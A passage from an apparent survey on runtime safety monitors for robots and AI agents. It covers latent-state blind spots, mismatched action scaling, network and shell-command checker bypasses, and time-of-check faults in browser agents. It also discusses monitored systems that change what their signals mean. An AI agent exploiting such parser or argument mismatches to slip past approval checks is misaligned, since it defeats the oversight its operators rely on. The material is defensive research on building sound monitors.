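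### When the sensors do not show the danger

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) chose tasks in which an ordinary camera shows the danger late or not at all. They distinguish two problems. In an *estimation gap*, the observations don't reveal whether the robot is already breaking a rule. In a *prediction gap*, a failure is visible once it happens but can't be reliably predicted from the observations.

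To test the estimation gap, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. An ordinary camera can show that the wax has melted but not how hot it is. The filter that used only this camera failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials, while a filter that also had an infrared camera lifted it in all 20.

In a simulated version of the task, a vehicle grew hotter while it was on a hot plate but looked burnt in the camera image only after it left. The safety policy, which relied only on camera images, learned to keep the vehicle on the plate, where no image would show a failure, and the vehicle overheated.

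In the test of the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. The camera could show spilled rice but not whether the bottle contained any. In 50 trials with a filled bottle, the camera-only world model assigned a spill probability below 0.2 to more than half of the action chunks that caused a spill. A world model that used a touch sensor on the gripper made this error once.

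Kim and colleagues also looked for a diagnostic that would reveal such gaps before anyone runs the robot. They train a linear probe to predict the safety label Y from the encoded observation X, then estimate what share of the uncertainty about the label the observation removes:

share removed = (H(Y) − probe's cross-entropy) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty without any observation, and the cross-entropy is the uncertainty that remains with the probe's predictions. A share of 0 means the probe predicts failure no better than the overall failure rate does, and a share of 1 means it leaves no uncertainty. The estimate is a lower bound, since a better probe might extract more information.

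In the wax task, the share was 0.221 for the ordinary camera and 0.801 for infrared. Their accuracies were much closer, at 87.0% and 96.9%. Accuracy is misleading when failures are rare. If 10% of images show a failure, a probe that labels every image "safe" is 90% accurate but detects no failures.

This diagnostic doesn't detect prediction gaps. In the rice task the camera scored 0.962, because a spill is visible once the rice is on the plate. Kim and colleagues therefore also had the world models predict 16 steps ahead and compared the predicted safety labels with what happened. The overall scores were again almost the same with and without touch, but where the two models disagreed, the one with touch was right about 75% of the time.

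### What the remedies recovered

For the wax, Kim and colleagues trained a world model to reconstruct both ordinary and infrared images from ordinary images alone, so the robot needed no infrared camera after training. The new filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with infrared input. The extra training had taught the filter that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it could not provide the current temperature. The share of uncertainty that the ordinary image removed was still low, at 0.15.

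For the rice, they left the world model alone and made the filter stricter. Using 50 recorded spills, they set each filter's threshold, intending to let through about 12% of the action chunks that would cause a spill. The camera-only filter had to block any chunk with a predicted spill probability of at least 0.02, compared with 0.24 for the filter with touch. Both then allowed a pour in 14% of trials with a filled bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the camera-only filter allowed it in 18% of trials and the filter with touch in 60%. The stricter threshold reduced misses but also caused needless refusals, as in the example with 90 safe transitions and 10 hazards.

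### When the encoder drops what the sensors show

An encoder can also discard plainly visible information if its training objective doesn't reward keeping it. Latent action models have a similar problem when they record background movement instead of the action.

Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, analysed a common training objective for world models. One term rewards the encoder for latent states that are easy to predict, and another stops it from giving every image the same state. They proved that an encoder can satisfy both terms perfectly while discarding every unstable mode, meaning every direction in which a small disturbance grows until the controller corrects it. In their construction, the stable part of the system evolves independently of the unstable part, so an encoder that keeps only the stable part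 predicts its next state without error. They propose also training the model to reconstruct the robot's actions from the first and last latent states of a sequence, which encourages the encoder to keep whatever the actions can influence.

*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) shows how a missing variable affects a safety guarantee. In one example, a cart on a track balances a pole, and the encoder keeps the pole's angle and speed of rotation but not the cart's position. Two simulated runs had identical latent states and motor commands throughout, but the cart left one end of the track after 9.0 seconds in the first run and the opposite end after 1.8 seconds in the second. Remembering earlier latent states would not have helped tell the runs apart, because their whole histories were the same.

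The world model's predictions in this example are also exact, so checking prediction error would not reveal the missing variable. Faulty latent dynamics, by contrast, do produce prediction errors. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, simulated a car that entered a slippery patch and moved 1.5 times as fast as its world model predicted. When the observed latent states stopped matching the predicted ones, their filter planned for a worse outcome than the model predicted and steered the car away from an obstacle that it hit under the other filters they tested. One of those filters, from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), treats a transition as unsafe when several learned predictors disagree about it, but in the slippery patch its predictors all made similar wrong predictions.

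A filter can still guarantee safety when a variable is missing if that variable's effect on safety is bounded, because the filter can keep a margin for the worst case. In another example, Mootz and colleagues define true safety as 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂, and the encoder keeps x₁ but drops x₂. When x₁ is 0.5, the filter calculates safety as 0.5. If x₂ can't exceed 0.8, true safety is at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the system is still safe. If x₂ can grow without limit, no margin is large enough.

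They also trained 60 small encoders for the cart, half of them with an extra term that rewarded encoding the cart's position. By their estimate, 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra term left room for a useful safety bound, while none of the 29 usable encoders without it did. Prediction error was slightly higher on average for the encoders with the extra term, so selecting for low prediction error would have favored the wrong group. All but one of the 60 kept the cart on the track in these tests, so the two groups differed in what a monitor could guarantee rather than in how the cart behaved.

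### Counting the needless refusals

The cart examples require the true state, which developers of real robots rarely have. In their November 2026 study, Mootz and colleagues measure the effect of missing information using recorded transitions, each labelled safe or hazardous. A neural encoder almost never produces the same latent state twice, so they group similar states into 100 clusters and similar actions into 9 bins. Each combination of a cluster and a bin is a *cell*. The *overlap* is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazardous transition.

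Suppose one cell holds 90 safe transitions and 10 hazards, a second holds 110 safe transitions, and a third holds 40 hazards. Of the 200 safe transitions, 90 share a cell with hazards, so the overlap is 45%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard has to refuse the first cell, so it refuses at least 45% of the safe transitions. The overlap is always the smallest share of safe transitions that such a filter can refuse.

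A practical filter uses a classifier rather than cells. The classifier gives each action a risk score, and the filter refuses actions whose score reaches a threshold. The study's theorem on calibrated filters applies when developers set this threshold by conformal prediction, the method that Yuan and colleagues used to decide when a robot should ask for help. With 598 held-out hazards and a permitted miss rate of 2%, the threshold is the 11th lowest score. A new hazard then has at most a 2% chance of scoring below the threshold, if it comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones and the developers fixed the encoder and classifier beforehand. ("Measuring how often the monitor is right" covers calibration in general.) The theorem holds for any latent state, even a useless one, because a poor classifier can meet the limit by refusing more safe actions.

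The test task was a simulated maze in which a planner pushed a ball towards a goal. A block stood in a random place. The camera images showed it, but the ball's position and speed readings didn't. When the filter refused an action, the ball braked. Mootz and colleagues compared three latent states:

- the planner's own, from the world model of Toso and colleagues, trained without safety labels;
- one from the same world model, trained jointly on its usual objectives and the safety labels;
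- one from a separate encoder, trained on safety labels alone.

They also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other.

| Latent state | Overlap | Hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Scene pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own | 96–97% | 1.8% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 0% |
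| Jointly trained | 94–96% | 2.1% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 10% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 86% |

At nearly the same miss rate, the filter with the separate encoder refused about half as many safe actions as the other two. The scene pairs suggest why, since the filter on the planner's latent state gave both scenes of every pair the same verdict. It refused both in 484 pairs and accepted both in 116, which resulted in 484 needless refusals and 116 missed hazards. The block doesn't move, so the world model could probably predict the ball's movement or reconstruct the pushes with little information about it.

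The 2% limit also hid this weakness, because it applies to all hazards combined. The filter on the planner's latent state met the limit overall but accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused.

In full runs of the planner, the separate encoder's filter cut the share of runs that ended against a wall from 37% to 6%, and the ball still reached 72% of the reachable goals, the same share as without a filter. The other two filters prevented slightly more of these collisions, but they stopped the planner so often that the ball reached only 39% and 32% of the goals.

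The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the separate encoder also had a different architecture and a much smaller latent state. Refusals also depend on how easily a classifier can use the information. The same small classifier refused 25.9% of safe actions when it had the full true state, more than it refused with the separate encoder. The scene pairs are therefore better evidence than the refusal rates of what each latent state contains. The study covers one maze and one world model.

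### The cost of naming hazards in advance

The separate encoder learned to keep information about the block because thousands of labelled transitions showed that touching it was a hazard. A simulator supplied those labels automatically. For the Skittles task, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets, then labelled the failures by hand.

Someone must also decide what counts as a hazard before training starts. Training an encoder only to predict collisions does not require it to preserve information about whether a glass contains water. A new rule about the guest's water would therefore require retraining the encoder as well as the classifier.

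Two methods make this less rigid. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor to estimate a fixed list of conditions, such as whether there has been enough space ahead throughout the last four steps. The monitor can then check any "and" or "or" combination of these without retraining, but a condition that isn't on the list still needs new training. On recorded driving data, it certified a rule requiring space in front and on both sides in 77% of time steps, although the rule held in practically all of them. With *AnySafe* (2025), a user specifies a hazard at run time by providing an image of it, and the filter avoids latent states that are too similar to the image's. The hazard doesn't have to be named beforehand, but the filter still compares latent states, so it can't use a detail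 that the encoder has dropped.

### Checking that the variable is there

Before judging a monitor's verdicts, a developer should therefore check that the monitor's input contains the safety variable. Scene pairs are a direct way to do this. For the water rule, the developer could photograph the same table once with a full glass and once with an empty one, changing nothing else, and encode both pictures.

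The robot needs another sensor if the pictures look the same, for instance because the glass is opaque, and another encoder if the pictures differ but the latent states don't. The size of the difference between latent states matters too. In the maze, Mootz and colleagues compared the distance between the two scenes of a pair with the typical distance between hazard scenes from different pairs. The ratio was about 0.00001 for the planner's latent state, 0.011 for the jointly trained one and 0.88 for the separate encoder. The jointly trained state kept some trace of the block, but the filter still distinguished the scenes in only a tenth of the pairs.

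The pairs also need to come from the moment when the monitor has to decide. The camera in Kim and colleagues' pouring task would have passed a test that used pictures of a clean plate and a plate covered in rice. The useful pair shows a full bottle and an empty one before the robot tilts either.

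## Making the monitor and the executor read an action the same way

A monitor can misjudge an action even when it has all the information it needs, if the executor interprets that action by different rules. Scaling is a simple example. Robot policies commonly output *normalized* actions, numbers on a standard scale such as −1 to 1. The executor converts these into physical units using statistics from a training dataset, such as the smallest and largest movements in it.

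Suppose the policy outputs 0.5 for the hand's forward movement. If n is the output and the movements in the dataset ran from low to high, the physical movement is

x = low + (n + 1)/2 × (high − low)

In one dataset the gripper moved between −2 and 2 cm per step, so an action encoded as 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 means 1 cm. In another it moved between −10 and 10 cm, so 0.5 means 5 cm. If a glass is 3 cm ahead, a monitor that uses the first dataset's statistics approves the step, but an executor that uses the second's moves the gripper into the glass.

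The direction can change as well. In a dataset where the hand mostly moved backwards, from −8 to 2 cm, an output of 0.5 means half a centimetre backwards, and 0 means 3 cm backwards. *Direction-Scale Decomposition in Action Representation* (2026) describes this problem in two real robot datasets, Bridge and VIOLA. Their statistics assign different tokens to an identical movement, and decoding with the wrong statistics can alter or even reverse the direction.

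### Keeping the scales the same

To convert an action correctly, a monitor needs to know the normalization scheme as well as the two scaling numbers for each dimension, and it may also need to know the action's time step. *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications* (2025) lists three common schemes, which use the minimum and maximum, percentiles, or the mean and standard deviation. Under the third, 0.5 means half a standard deviation above the mean. *VLA Foundry* (2026), a framework for training these policies, can give each time step in a chunk its own statistics, so 0.5 may mean one distance at the first step and another at the tenth.

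The statistics can change while a robot is in use. *FAN* (2026) considers policies that developers keep training on new data, and points out that new statistics change the physical meaning of a prediction. The monitor therefore has to switch to the new statistics at the same moment as the executor.

*Same Weights, Different Robot* (2026) examines what happens when someone selects the wrong statistics for a trained policy. The camera image, starting position and normalized output can stay the same while the physical movement changes. The paper proposes giving the statistics a version number and a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes), and checking both as part of the policy's documentation. A monitor and an executor could compare hashes before the robot moves.

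The size of the error can also be calculated in advance. If the monitor's range has midpoint m and half-width h, and the executor's has m′ and h′, a movement that the monitor decodes as a is really

a′ = m′ + (h′/h)(a − m)

Here both midpoints are 0, but the monitor uses a half-width of 2 cm and the executor uses 10 cm, so every movement is five times as large as the monitor calculates.

Using one range for all datasets would remove the problem, but the range would have to cover the largest movements. With 256 bins, widening it from ±2 cm to ±10 cm makes each bin 0.78 mm wide instead of 0.16 mm. The monitor could instead read the command after the executor has converted it to centimetres. It then wouldn't need the statistics, but it would have less time to act.

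### What a network monitor cannot know

Network security met the general problem in the 1990s. A network monitor watches packets on their way to many different computers and has to work out how each computer will interpret them. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, give three reasons why it may get this wrong:

- **Incomplete analysis.** The monitor may not handle everything the protocol allows, such as messages that arrive in pieces.
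- **Different receivers.** Standards don't settle every unusual case. If two packets give different contents for the same part of a message, some operating systems keep the first version and others don't.
- **Unknown delivery.** The monitor may not know whether a packet that passes it will reach its destination.

Better programming can fix the first problem, but the other two depend on facts that the traffic doesn't contain. Ptacek and Newsham showed in 1998 that senders could get past commercial monitors by exploiting differences in how the monitor and the executor read the same traffic.

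One response is to treat ambiguous traffic as suspicious, but this causes false alarms because ordinary networks carry a fair amount of odd, harmless traffic. The alarms are also less informative, since they indicate only that an attack might be under way.

Another approach is for the monitor to follow every possible interpretation. Handley and colleagues give the example of a login session in which the monitor cannot determine whether the Backspace or the Delete character erases a letter. It can run one analysis for each possibility, and one of them will be right throughout. This stops working when each new packet can add another choice. Four independent choices between two versions give 16 interpretations, and twenty give more than a million.

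### Rewriting the traffic

Handley and colleagues proposed a *normalizer*, a device that sits in the path of incoming traffic and rewrites it so that only one interpretation remains. (The name is unrelated to normalized actions.) For example, if a sender transmits part of a message twice with different contents, the normalizer can replace the second version with the first, so that the monitor and the receiver get the same text.

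To find the ambiguities, they went through each protocol's packet header field by field. For each field, they considered the possible values, how receivers might interpret them differently, what the normalizer could do, and what that would break. They identified 73 normalizations and implemented 54 of them in their program, norm.

On a PC that cost less than $1,000 at the time, norm processed about 101,000 packets per second of typical traffic, compared with 727,000 for copying the packets without examining them. The test ran entirely in memory, so it left out the work of receiving and sending packets. Handley and colleagues concluded that an optimized version could keep up with a two-way 100-megabit-per-second link. When they cut the packets into small fragments and shuffled the fragments over long stretches, norm's output fell to 19 megabits per second.

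Rewriting packets also breaks some legitimate uses. Raising the limit on how many hops a packet may travel makes delivery more certain but disables traceroute, a diagnostic program that relies on low limits. Another rewrite interferes with how computers discover the largest packet a route can carry.

Restarting the normalizer causes a problem much like the robot's scaling error. When two computers open a connection, they can agree on a multiplier for a number that later packets contain. The later packets don't repeat the multiplier, so a normalizer that starts in the middle of a connection can't tell what value the number represents. Handley and colleagues knew of no fully reliable way to infer the multiplier. A site could forbid multipliers, which slows fast long-distance connections, or save the normalizer's records across restarts.

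A normalizer can't remove every ambiguity. TCP, the protocol that carries most web and email traffic, lets a sender mark a point in the data as urgent. If the sender marks the "b" in "robot", the receiving program may get "robot" or "root", depending on its settings. Both results are valid, and the packet doesn't show which one the program will get.

### Learning how each receiver interprets traffic

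The monitor can instead learn how each computer on the network resolves ambiguous traffic. Active Mapping, a method published in 2003, builds profiles of this behavior and of the network's layout. The monitor then looks up the profile of the computer that a packet is addressed to. This adds little work at run time and leaves the traffic unchanged, so diagnostic programs continue to work. However, a profile can become wrong when someone updates a computer or changes the network.

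A robot developer could build such a profile by sending an output of 0.5 with nothing near the arm and measuring how far the hand moves. If it moved 5 cm instead of 1 cm, the developer would know the statistics were wrong before the robot went near a glass. This test would apply the network method directly, but it doesn't seem to have been tried as a safeguard for robot monitors.

### Languages on which two parsers can agree

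Normalizers and profiles both deal with existing protocols. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) argues for designing input languages so that the problem doesn't arise. A *parser* is a program that works out the structure of an input according to a grammar, the set of rules that defines valid inputs. If two components exchange messages, their parsers must agree.

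Whether an algorithm can verify this agreement depends on how complex the language is. For languages up to a class called deterministic context-free, which includes many languages with nested brackets, an algorithm can determine whether two grammars accept exactly the same inputs. For more complex classes the question is *undecidable*, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for every pair of grammars. Most network protocols fall into these more complex classes because they contain length fields, which are numbers that determine where another part of the message ends.

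Sassaman and colleagues conclude that adding a monitor to a vulnerable program is not a viable long-term solution, because the monitor has to duplicate the program's parsing and nobody can verify in general that the two parsers match. They recommend making input languages as simple as the task allows. They also criticize the old internet maxim that programs should be liberal in what they accept, because each program may be liberal in a different way.

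The undecidability result is narrower than this conclusion because it rules out only a method that works for every pair of grammars. It doesn't prevent developers from proving that two particular parsers agree, or from using the same parser twice. But two parsers can accept the same inputs and still interpret them differently. Two calculators may both accept "8 − 3 − 2", but one that works from the left gives 3 and one that works from the right gives 7. This can happen even with very simple input languages. In the scaling example, the input was just a list of seven numbers, and the monitor still confused 5 cm with 1 cm.

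### Command checkers and shells

Coding agents have the same problem with shell commands. Before a command runs, a checker parses it and decides whether to allow it, refuse it or ask the user. If the checker allows it, the agent passes the original text to the shell, which parses it again. In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) counted 171 public security advisories between July 2025 and October 2026 about ways to bypass this approval step. Of these, 58 concerned ten mainstream coding agents and tools, and 113 concerned one open-source agent, OpenClaw. These counts reflect how closely people examined each product as well as how secure it was.

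Li tested the checkers of eight agents without modifying them. Each command went both to the checker and to a real shell in an isolated container, where monitoring software recorded which programs ran and which files changed. A violation was a command that the checker allowed and whose effects broke the rules. There were three kinds of mismatch:

- **Parsing.** The checker and the shell divided the text into different commands.
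- **Arguments.** They agreed on the command, but the checker treated a program as read-only when some of its options write files or start other programs.
- **Confinement.** In one product, approving a command also switched off the sandbox that would have contained it.

The argument mismatches were the most widespread. On 55 commands built from permitted inspection programs, every checker allowed violations, from 9 for the strictest to 47 for the most permissive. In the product with the confinement fault, the read-only sandbox on its own prevented lasting file changes in all 55 cases. Once the user added rules approving the inspection programs, 39 of the 55 commands ran outside the sandbox and lost that protection.

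Li then had two language models operate the complete products. Prohibited effects occurred with all eight products and both models, although in one product the default settings permitted them. Li asked the models directly for the test commands, so the trials show that violations can happen in practice, but not how often they do.

### Executing what was checked

Li's repair, ShellPlan, removes the second parse. It works as follows:

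1. It accepts only a restricted part of the shell language and asks the user about anything else.
2. It translates the command once into a typed plan, in which programs, arguments and output files are separate labelled items.
3. It compares each program's arguments with a list of permitted forms, and checks them again once the shell's variables have been filled in.
4. It starts the programs in the plan directly, without passing any text to a shell.

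ShellPlan allowed none of 4,174 test commands that would have broken the rules, and none of another 316 commands that were not read-only. It referred 12 of 161 harmless read-only commands (7.5%) to the user. The checkers that referred fewer than 4% of the harmless commands under the same rules allowed 12 to 53 of the 316 commands that were not read-only.

The third step matters as much as removing the second parse. An earlier version of ShellPlan without the lists of permitted arguments still allowed 32 of the 55 argument violations. But each list is also an interpretation of a program's options and can be wrong. Li compared the lists with the actual programs on 1,213 options. The first round found nine disagreements about which options take a value, and none remained in the end.

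In a benchmark with ten language models, attacks succeeded in 62 of 90 runs with no checker and in none with ShellPlan. A language model acting as the checker let 6 attacks succeed and took about 6 seconds per task, compared with 1.3 milliseconds for ShellPlan. ShellPlan's main drawback was that models completed fewer harmless tasks. The six strongest models completed 56 of 60 with it and all 60 without a checker, but the four smaller models fell from 33 of 40 to 18 because they were worse at rephrasing commands that ShellPlan had refused. No person was available to approve commands in this test, so refusals did more harm than they would with a user present.

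The share of read-only steps that ShellPlan accepts also depends on how an agent usually writes its commands. In recorded sessions from one collection, ShellPlan accepted 75% of these steps. In a second collection it accepted none of the 108, because every command began by changing the working folder, which ShellPlan doesn't support.

A zero failure rate on test commands doesn't prove safety. Reviews of two earlier versions found eight and then six security flaws, and a third review found one more edge case in the final version. ShellPlan also differs from the real shell in places. One harmless command should have printed "hello world" after a label, but ShellPlan printed only the label. Executing the checked plan guarantees that the monitor and the executor use the same interpretation, but that interpretation may differ from what the agent meant.

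Tether applies a similar principle to a command's effects. It examines the same file changes that it later makes permanent, so it doesn't have to predict how the shell will parse the command.

### When the screen changes before the click

Even when the monitor and the executor interpret an action the same way, that interpretation can be out of date by the time the action runs. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault, in which a program checks a condition and then acts as though it still holds after something has changed. The 2026 survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* found only two papers on this class of fault in agents.

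*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a web browser. An agent may take ten seconds to plan a click, and an advertisement that loads in the meantime can cover the link it planned to click. The paper writes Bind(a, s) for what the action a refers to when the page is in state s. The fault occurs when Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂), where s₁ is the page's state when the agent examined it and s₂ is its state when the agent acts.

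The study tested ten agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. The layout changed in five of the cases. The seven agents that clicked screen coordinates hit the wrong target in all five, while the three that selected page elements by identity never did. If an element had disappeared, the action usually just failed.

Selecting by identity didn't help when the target stayed the same but its meaning changed. In one test, the agent was told to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was planning. The "buy" button was still the right target, but clicking it would now break the instruction. All ten agents failed every case like this, and every case in which a login code or a puzzle expired.

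The fix is to check the page again just before acting. The browser records changes to the page's structure, text and layout while the agent plans, and if any of them is relevant, the system cancels the action and alerts the user. Jiang and colleagues added this check to one agent and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The fault had occurred in every case without the check, but in none with it. Telling the agent in its prompt to watch for page changes made no difference.

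The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step and left about 0.13 seconds between the check and the click, compared with roughly ten seconds before. Its main drawback is needless interruptions, because many pages change for reasons unrelated to the task. If an advertisement refreshed every 30 seconds and the check counted that as a relevant change, a third of ten-second planning periods would end in a cancelled action. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but their main tests don't measure how often it happens. A cancelled action also leaves the task unfinished, even when it prevents a fault.

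They suggest that browsers could close the remaining gap by accepting an action together with a condition, such as the identity and position of the button, and carrying it out only if the condition still holds. *Nexus* (2026) does something similar with numbered snapshots of a page. In a test with only two attempts per experimental condition, it rejected actions that referred to an older snapshot before they had any effect. But if the page changed and nobody took a new snapshot, the outdated action went through.

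### When data changes between two tool calls

The survey's other paper, *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), looks at changes between one tool call and the next. For example, an agent might find a free hour in a shared calendar, then book it after a colleague has already taken it. Lilienthal and Hong reviewed 66 tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work by hand and judged that 56 could go wrong in this way.

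The most effective of the repairs tested combined the check and the action into a single tool, which removed the language model's reasoning step between them. All the defences together shortened the gap between check and action from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds, but the share of completed runs that contained the fault fell only from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three of the 66 tasks. An automatic detector, which classified pairs of tools from their descriptions, found 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. It probably missed so many because whether a pair is risky depends on the request. For example, reading a calendar is a check if the agent then books an hour, but not if it then sends an unrelated message.

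### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | What can still go wrong | Evidence on agents |
|---|---|---|
| One shared parser | Programs interpret their own arguments | 32 of 55 argument violations remained in Li's early version |
| Typed actions with checked arguments | The list of permitted forms may be wrong | None of the 55 remained |
| Executing exactly what was checked | The system refuses unfamiliar commands, and the state may change | No successful attacks in 90 runs, but fewer harmless tasks completed |
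| Checking again before execution | A gap of 0.13 seconds, and needless interruptions | 14 cases with one browser agent |
| Combining check and action | A gap of 0.08 seconds | Mainly timing, in one set-up |
| Comparing fingerprints of scaling statistics | Both components may have the same wrong statistics | Proposed for robots |

These repairs address different faults, so a monitor may need several of them. ShellPlan combines two when it writes to a file, checking the file's location when it approves the plan and again when it opens the file. In a stress test, another process kept changing the folder during 1,000 attempted writes. None ended up outside the permitted area, but 741 ended in errors that the program didn't handle.

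The measurements all come from software agents, where the executor can often look up the state again in a fraction of a second, whereas a robot has to observe its surroundings again. FOREWARN needs several seconds to choose a plan, long enough for a guest to move a glass into the gripper's path. A robot's action could also include a condition, such as "continue only if the glass is within 1 cm of its earlier position", but the monitor would have to keep interpreting camera images while the arm moves to check it.

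## When the monitored system can change what its signals mean

The monitors described so far work only if a signal still means what it meant when their developers built them. Kernel memory has to keep the layout the developers learned, and a direction in a latent state has to keep tracking the same property of the scene. Someone who controls the monitored system may change what its signals mean on purpose, which creates the strong semantic gap. A developer may also change it by accident when retraining a policy.

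### Three classes of attack on introspection

The deliberate case has a longer history in research on operating systems. Jain and colleagues group attacks on virtual machine introspection by what the intruder changes in the guest:

- **Redirected kernel functions.** The intruder makes the kernel run other code in place of one of its own functions, so a request for information can return a false answer.
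- **Altered kernel data.** The intruder leaves the kernel's code alone but changes the values it works with, so unmodified code gives wrong results.
- **Altered data layouts.** The intruder changes how the kernel arranges its data after the monitor's developers have learned the arrangement, so the monitor mistakes one field for another.

| Attack class | Defence | What the defender has to trust |
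|---|---|---|
| Redirected functions | The hypervisor makes kernel code and function pointers read-only, or an administrator approves each add-on module | The system started clean, and the administrator can recognize a harmful module |
| Altered data | The monitor scans memory for values that a healthy kernel would never contain | The source code or training copy was clean, the developers know every important pattern, and each violation lasts long enough to show up in a single scan |
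| Altered layouts | The defences against redirected functions, plus others that stop an intruder from taking control of what the kernel executes | The operating system is benign and behaves the same way in training and in use |

Kernel code is fairly easy to protect because it rarely changes. Function pointers, which hold the addresses of functions, are harder to protect because many of them share a page of memory with values that the kernel has to keep updating, such as a file's size. The Lares system protected such pages, which slowed the guest substantially. HookSafe avoids most of this slowdown by moving the pointers to a separate read-only area, but its developers had to modify the kernel, and someone still has to decide which code may add new pointers.

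Scanning for altered data requires a list of facts that always hold in a healthy kernel. Linux has several hundred types of data structure, and many papers concentrate on a few troublesome ones, such as the process record. An intruder needs only one type that the developers overlooked. Jain and colleagues doubt that defenders can ever be confident they have found every fact that matters for security, but they still value a partial defence because it makes malicious software harder to write.

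Attacks that alter layouts are unusual in this literature because its standard assumptions rule them out. An intruder would first have to control what the kernel executes, which other defences are supposed to prevent. But the attack becomes realistic if the operating system itself is malicious. It could then behave one way while developers study it and another way in use, as some malware already does when it detects analysis.

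### Why the strong gap is open

The case for calling the strong gap open can be put in five steps:

1. A monitor outside the guest receives only bytes and register values, so it needs rules for interpreting them.
2. Developers get these rules from an expert, from the guest's source code or from a clean copy of the guest.
3. The rules give correct results only while the running guest uses its memory in the same way.
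4. Someone who controls the guest can change how it uses its memory.
5. Each existing defence against such changes relies on some other part of the guest being sound.

The monitor's output is therefore reliable only if part of the guest is trustworthy. But the monitor was moved outside the guest because the guest could not be trusted. Jain and colleagues found that many introspection systems contradict their stated purpose by relying on this assumption, often without listing it.

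The argument depends mostly on step 5, which the defences in the table support because they depend on each other. Facts learned about the kernel's data help little if an intruder can replace the kernel's code, so defences against altered data usually assume a defence against redirected functions. That defence in turn assumes a clean start and a good administrator. A data scan could in principle detect tampering by an untrusted module, but the defence it relies on usually works by keeping such modules out, so the two together can't allow them either.

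The weak gap counts as solved because tools such as Virtuoso and VMST can produce working interpreters for many systems with little or no hand-written description. These tools assume there is a benign copy of the operating system that behaves like the monitored one, an assumption that the strong version of the problem removes.

Step 5 describes the systems that existed in 2014 and does not prove that no defence could do better. Jain and colleagues call the strong gap unsolved rather than unsolvable, and say it is unclear whether gradually improving existing tools would ever remove the remaining trust. They also accept that assuming a benign guest is often reasonable, for instance when a machine starts clean and the intruder arrives later.

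Jain and colleagues' conclusion is now twelve years old, but the newer introspection work described earlier gives little reason to reverse it. RealmEye, from 2026, protects the monitor from an untrusted hypervisor, which they treat as a separate problem. Its detection of one real rootkit doesn't show that it could interpret a guest that misleads it in unexpected ways.

### Defences that need less trust

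Some defences require less trust in the guest because they rely less on how it organises its internal data. *Architectural Introspection and Applications* (Litty, 2010) restricts the monitor to facts that the hardware and outside conventions impose on any guest, such as how the processor translates memory addresses and the format of program files, which compilers and operating systems have to share. These interfaces rarely change because many separate products depend on them, whereas an operating system's developers can rearrange its internal data without consulting anyone.

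Litty's system Patagonix uses a hypervisor to identify the programs running in a guest operating system. It marks pages of memory as no-execute, so the first attempt to run code from a page passes control to the hypervisor, which compares the page with a database of known programs. The guest can omit a program from its own process list, but it can't run the program without the processor fetching its instructions. The approach worked on both Windows and Linux guests.

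Patagonix identifies code but not its purpose. A permitted program can still do harm when run with the wrong arguments, as Li's tests of command checkers showed. Someone also has to decide which programs belong in the database.

A monitor of a learned policy can also use facts from outside the policy. A robot's hand can't reach the guest's glass unless the joints turn, so a position calculated from the joint sensors stays correct whatever the policy's tokens or internal vectors have come to mean. Similarly, a coding agent can't write to a file without a system call. The policy can't easily alter these facts, but they are limited. The joint sensors don't measure water, and the system call doesn't record why the agent made it.

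A monitor can also look for contradictions between two sources. The Lycosid system compared the page-table address in the processor's register with the address in the record of the process that was supposedly running. The register determines which memory the processor uses, so a mismatch is evidence that the record is false. Jain and colleagues liken this to a method in distributed computing that identifies a faulty machine by contradictions among its signed messages. They recommend looking for contradictions throughout a guest's life, not just between training and use.

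They also suggest continuing to train the monitor on the live guest. This would weaken the assumption that the guest behaves the same way in training and in use, but if the guest already misbehaves, the monitor may learn the misbehaviour as normal. Jain and colleagues describe a similar problem with clean copies. A monitor trained on an operating system with a vendor's hidden back door would treat the back door as expected behaviour.

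For software agents, AgentSight compares the model's messages with the system calls in this way. The method depends on the two sources being hard to alter together, because if a single intruder can change both, they may match and still be wrong.

### Evidence that is easy to check

A guest can also supply evidence for its own actions. InkTag, which Jain and colleagues describe as an example of *paraverification*, protects an application from the operating system beneath it. Suppose the application asks for a file to appear in its memory:

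1. The application makes the request to the operating system and reports the same request to the hypervisor.
2. The operating system changes the application's page tables and tells the hypervisor which request the change serves.
3. The hypervisor checks that the change affects a suitable region of memory, that the register values returned to the application make sense, and that the file's contents match stored hashes.

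The hypervisor compares the operating system's claim about the file with things it can check itself. This is much easier than reconstructing the claim from raw memory, and it doesn't require knowing how the operating system found the file. The operating system can still withhold information, but it can't easily get the hypervisor to accept the wrong file.

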